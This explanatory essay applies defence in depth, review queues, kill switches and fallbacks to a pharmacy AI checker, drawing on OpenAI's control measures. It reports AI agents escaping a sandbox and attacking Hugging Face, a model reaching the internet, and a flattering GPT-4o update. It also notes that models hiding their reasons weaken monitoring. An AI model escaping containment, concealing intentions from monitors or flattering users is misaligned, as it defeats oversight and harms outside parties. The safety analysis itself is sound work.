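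OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from that without knowing how often staff used the model. The company also warned that its replays of earlier situations were an imperfect test, because the model doesn't always repeat what it did before.

More pauses followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra on 7 August until it met stricter security requirements. The company also required the model to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before more staff could use it. In September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most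 capable models for 11 days.

These pauses show that OpenAI will go back a stage, or stay where it is, even when that puts it at some disadvantage. Its rule for going forward is less exact than a harm budget. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards meet that standard, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

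In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter requirement for the research stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI.

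## Protecting and stopping a wide deployment

Some faults will get through even a careful rollout, and by then the checker may be running in all 10,000 shops. The chain needs other safeguards to protect patients from wrong approvals. It must also be able to switch the checker off quickly and keep dispensing without it.

### Five levels of defence

Nuclear engineers protect reactors by defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that harm needs more than one of them to fail. The standard account, INSAG-10, comes from a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. A pharmacy chain could build something similar:

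| Level | Purpose in a nuclear plant | Possible equivalent for the pharmacy checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through cautious design and good construction | A fixed, tested version that handles only the kinds of prescription it was tested on |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and correct it | An alarm when the share of approved prescriptions suddenly changes |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | A separate program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum |
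| 4 | Keep a severe accident from getting worse | A switch that turns off every checker, and pharmacists who take over |
| 5 | Limit harm outside the plant after a release | Calls to patients and a warning to hospitals |

Early reactors generally had only three levels of defence. Engineers added plans for severe accidents as they learned from cases such as the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster drew attention to emergency planning outside the plant. The scheme is still in use, and the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

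Prevention comes first, because a plant that has left its normal state is harder to predict. But the IAEA's advisers say that a strong level of defence doesn't excuse a weak one. Plans for severe accidents can't make up for a poor design, and emergency plans are needed even when the design is good. Operators also shouldn't keep a plant running when one element of its defences is missing just because the others are in place.

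Most reactor faults take a fairly long time to develop into a severe accident, so staff can often work out what is wrong and repair it. But a bad software update can make every checker in the chain start approving everything in the same minute.

### Independent layers and shared failures

As an illustration, suppose the chain receives 10,000 prescriptions a day that would harm the patient if nobody caught the error. Four layers of protection each miss a tenth of the errors that reach them. If the layers fail independently, the number that get through is

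10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 a day.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the errors get past every layer for the same reason. All 100 of those errors reach patients, along with about one of the rest. A fifth layer with the same weakness would stop less than one more error a day.

A wrong patient record could cause such a failure. If it gives a baby's weight as 70 kilograms instead of 7, the pharmacist, the checker and the program that blocks high doses will all judge the dose by the same wrong number. The IAEA's advisers recommend keeping safety systems physically apart to protect against dangers such as fire, and using different designs to protect against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. In the pharmacy, an assistant who weighs the baby at the counter would add more protection than another program that reads the record.

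Independent layers are also easier to test. The chain would have to test 30,000 dangerous prescriptions without a miss to show that all four layers together miss no more than one in 10,000, but only about 30 to show that a single layer misses no more than one in ten. These smaller tests are enough only if the layers are independent, which testing each layer separately can't show. Sending 300 dangerous prescriptions through all four layers would give the chain a 95 per cent chance of finding a shared weakness that affects 1 per cent of such prescriptions, but finding one that affects one in 10,000 would again take 30,000.

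As the chain expands, it meets more dangerous prescriptions. If it wants no more than one a day to reach a patient, the combined miss rate has to fall as fast as the number of shops grows:

| Shops | Dangerous prescriptions a day | Highest acceptable miss rate | Independent layers needed if each misses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

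If 1 per cent of errors get past every layer, adding more layers can't bring the combined miss rate below one in 100, so the chain would have to stop at 100 shops.

The managers may reasonably ask why total harm should stay constant, since a larger chain also prevents more mistakes. The main reason, as with breakdowns, is that many errors may happen at once, and hospitals can't treat thousands of overdoses in one morning. The IAEA's advisers similarly say that the number and strength of a nuclear plant's defences should depend partly on how much radioactive material it holds.

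### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI described its version of defence in depth in November 2026. It trains its models to behave as intended, confines them in closed environments called sandboxes, uses safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitors what the models do. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, to find weaknesses first.

OpenAI says the July attack on Hugging Face showed that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, the attack began during tests in which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. OpenAI had also switched off the hacking filters for one of the models. By the nuclear standard, OpenAI should have delayed the tests until the monitors and filters were back on.

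The four layers are probably not fully independent either. Monitoring works best when a model writes down what it intends to do, and OpenAI notes that a model that mentions its plan to cheat is easier to catch. If training produces a model that misbehaves and conceals its reasons, the alignment and monitoring layers will both be weak. OpenAI measures how easy its models are to monitor during training and before deployment, which may reveal the problem but doesn't make the layers independent.

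The monitoring layer has several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists automated probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Diario TI explains that the early stages use little computing power and the later ones more. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. It also sends the reviewer model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes don't flag.

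The pharmacy chain could copy the random check by having a pharmacist recheck 5 per cent of the bottles the checker approves, or about five per shop per day. If the pharmacist recognises the fault when she sees it, the chain has a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 59 occurrences. The misread "weekly" occurs about 100 times a day across the whole chain, so a pharmacist would probably find it on the first day. With only 100 shops it occurs once a day, and finding it could take two months.

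Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies with the type of work. A developer can buy more computing power as use grows, but adding experienced people at the same rate is much harder.

### When human review fills up

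Human reviewers can spend most of their time on false alarms. Suppose the checker wrongly approves 100 of the chain's million prescriptions a day. A monitoring program catches 99 of these but also flags 1 per cent of the correct approvals, or almost 10,000, so only about one alert in 100 is genuine. If a pharmacist can review 20 alerts an hour, the chain needs more than 50 pharmacists reviewing alerts for ten hours a day.

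A second program could dismiss 95 per cent of the false alarms and keep 95 per cent of the genuine ones. That would leave about 594 alerts a day, including 94 genuine ones. Three pharmacists could in theory review them all, but they would be busy 99 per cent of the time, and delays become very long well before reviewers are fully occupied.

For the simplest kind of queue, the length of the delay follows from a short calculation. Prescriptions arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. One pharmacist can review μ an hour on average, and her review times vary randomly. Let L be the average number of prescriptions waiting or under review, and W the average time that each one spends there. A new prescription finds L others ahead of it and then needs its own review, so

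W = (L + 1)/μ.

Over a long period, L is also equal to the arrival rate times the average stay, or λW. Putting this into the first equation gives

W = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose the checker in each shop handles ten prescriptions an hour and refers 2 per cent of them to a pharmacist at a regional centre, who can review 20 an hour. With 80 shops, 16 referrals arrive an hour, so she is busy 80 per cent of the time and each referral takes 15 minutes on average, including the wait. With 95 shops, 19 arrive an hour, she is busy 95 per cent of the time, and each takes an hour on average. With 99 shops the average is five hours, and with 100 the queue grows without limit.

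Larger teams return referrals faster. Ten pharmacists sharing one queue for 950 shops are also busy 95 per cent of the time, but each referral takes only about eight minutes, because one of them is usually about to become free. But even a large team falls behind if referrals arrive faster than it can review them. If the checkers become less certain and refer 2.6 per cent of prescriptions instead of 2, the ten pharmacists will receive almost 250 referrals an hour and can review only 200. Because the checkers are identical, this is likely to happen in every region at once, so no other region will have pharmacists to lend.

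Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study how a manager should use scarce reviewers when an AI system's reliability changes over time. In their model, each case has a risk score, and the manager either leaves it to the AI system or sends it to a queue of human experts. The system switches at random between more and less reliable periods, which they call reliability drift. The manager should send a case to a person whenever

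expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of a review + shadow price of capacity.

The shadow price is the extra future delay caused by adding one case to the queue. It rises with the backlog, so a manager with a long queue should send only the riskiest cases to people. When the AI system becomes less reliable, she should send more, as long as the added harm from errors outweighs the harm from a more crowded queue.

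Wang and Rachev also prove that no policy works if the cases managers have judged too risky to leave to the system arrive faster than experts can handle them, averaged over good and bad periods. Either the queue grows for ever or some of these cases go through without review. The only remedies are more reviewers or fewer cases.

Staying within that limit doesn't prevent long delays. Suppose a pharmacist can review 20 prescriptions an hour, and receives 15 an hour when the checker is reliable and 40 when it isn't. If the checker is unreliable a tenth of the time, she receives an average of 17.5 an hour, which is below her capacity. But one bad ten-hour day leaves a backlog of 200 prescriptions, and at her spare capacity of five an hour she needs 40 hours of reliable operation to clear it.

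Wang and Rachev tested their policy in a simulation of content moderation. Its average cost was 26, compared with 58 for a fixed cut-off, and its rate of severe errors was 2.5 per cent, compared with 41 per cent. But the fixed cut-off appears to have been a poor choice, since it left the reviewers almost idle. With the paper's costs and arrival rates, a fixed rule that sends the riskier half of the cases to people should cost about 22, less than any policy in the comparison. (The paper gives the capacity of five reviewers who each handle 1.2 cases a minute as 7.5 cases a minute, but it should be 6.) The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much a flexible policy saves, although the argument for adjusting to the queue doesn't depend on it.

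The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or get tired. Following it in a pharmacy would give some patients who come during the evening rush less protection than those who come in the morning. A prescription can wait if a delay would do little harm, but another patient may need insulin tonight, so the pharmacists should take urgent prescriptions first.

### Harm before a halt

The damage that a fault does before someone stops the system is roughly

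uses per hour × fault rate × hours until the stop.

At its busiest, the chain checks 100,000 prescriptions an hour. If a fault spoils 1 per cent of them and the chain needs an hour to stop the checker, it makes

100,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 bad checks.

With the checker in 1 per cent of the shops, the same fault causes 10 bad checks in an hour. With it in every shop, the managers would have to stop all the checkers within 36 seconds to keep the total at 10.

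Wide use can also reveal a fault sooner. Suppose the managers act after 20 complaints, and one bad check in ten leads to an immediate complaint. The 20th complaint then comes after about 200 bad checks, however many shops use the checker. That takes about 20 opening hours with 100 shops and 12 minutes with all 10,000. If the managers need another half hour to decide and switch off the checkers, there will be about 205 bad checks with 100 shops and 700 with 10,000. The full deployment therefore does about three and a half times as much harm, instead of 100 times as much.

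This advantage disappears if harm takes days to show. If the first patients complain after five days, the full chain will have made 50,000 bad checks, and the 100 shops will have made 500. The chain would gain far more from finding such a fault sooner than from a faster switch.

OpenAI's published figures for its alert and stop times are self-reported. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. When a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, it expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

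If every step took as long as these limits allow, about 61 minutes would pass between the first sign of a problem and the halt, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of that. At the pharmacy's rate of 1,000 bad checks an hour, roughly 10 of about 1,010 would happen after the decision to stop. Automatic switches are still useful, because a decision does little good if nobody can carry it out, but the chain would save more patients by deciding sooner.

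OpenAI was faster than its time limits in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today reports that monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran its new monitors on records of the July attack. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong, and Diario TI notes that the company has published no independent validation.

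*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says it has other ways to take down the models it offers to the public. Each research job needs permission from Control Room before the model can produce more output, and if Control Room breaks down, OpenAI's computers reject every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the company hasn't disclosed independent test results, how often it has used the system to stop work, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

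Outsiders may soon know more about OpenAI's monitoring. METR's agreement with the company includes a separate assessment of it, according to ITPro. The same article reports that California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

After stopping a faulty checker, the chain still has to reach the affected patients. If it stops the checker after an hour but can't tell which 1,000 of the 100,000 checks were bad, it has to call all 100,000 patients. Each shop would have ten calls to make, and at five minutes a call, two staff could finish in half an hour. If the chain took five days to stop the checker, each shop would have 500 calls, or more than 40 hours of work, and many patients would already have taken the medicine. A record of which version of the checker approved each bottle, and why, could shorten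 the list of patients to call considerably.

### Withdrawing a system that people depend on

An AI system's fallback is the people or older systems that take over when it is withdrawn. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it could go back to the previous version. An organisation with no fallback may hesitate to stop a system even when it knows about a fault.

Airlines had a fallback when governments grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software installed on every 737 MAX acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

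After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later. Governments around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

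About 387 of the aircraft were in service at the time. Southwest Airlines, the largest operator, had 34 in a fleet of around 750. Airlines cancelled flights and kept older aircraft in use for longer. This was expensive, but they could do it because the type was still new. Boeing had orders for thousands more. If the fault had been discovered after Boeing delivered them, the airlines would have had far fewer other aircraft to use.

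The pharmacy chain will lose its fallback if it uses the checker to save on staff. Suppose each shop used to have two pharmacists and lets one go when the checker arrives. If the chain does this in 100 shops and then has to withdraw the checker, the other 9,900 can lend it 100 pharmacists. If it does so everywhere, it needs 10,000 pharmacists at once. With staff able to work 10 per cent more than usual in an emergency, and to take on prescriptions from other shops, the share x of shops that can safely lose a pharmacist is given by

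(1 − x/2) × 1.1 = 1,

which makes x about 18 per cent. The chain could install the checker in all 10,000 shops, but it should reduce the staff in no more than about 1,800.

The remaining pharmacists must also be able to work well without the checker. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and a trial there randomly assigned examinations to take place with or without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

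Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, in examinations done without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

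The comparison was not randomised, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the workload nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382 including those with AI, and that this might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres see patients from their waiting lists. They also acknowledge that rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as might happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

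The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. The doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent of examinations before they had any AI. Earlier trials had found that AI increases detection, so either the doctors' own performance had dropped by more than the AI could make up, or the patients and working conditions had changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish how much skill people lose by working with AI, and it provides no direct evidence about pharmacists.

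Even a moderate loss of skill could change whether managers should withdraw a system. In the earlier example, the chain's pharmacists make 10,000 mistakes a day without the checker and about 5,000 with it. If a new fault adds 6,000, the total rises to 11,000 and the managers should switch the checker off. But if pharmacists who are out of practice would make 15,000 mistakes without it, switching it off would add 4,000. The managers would then be right to keep a faulty checker that they would have refused to install.

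The chain can test its fallback by practising it. The IAEA's advisers want nuclear plants to rehearse their emergency plans periodically, and the chain could similarly switch off the checker in each shop for one day a year, on different dates. If the checker prevents an average of half a mistake per shop per day, this would let through about 5,000 mistakes a year unless the chain brought in extra pharmacists on those days. One day a year might not keep the staff in practice, though. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, but their detection rate in those examinations fell.
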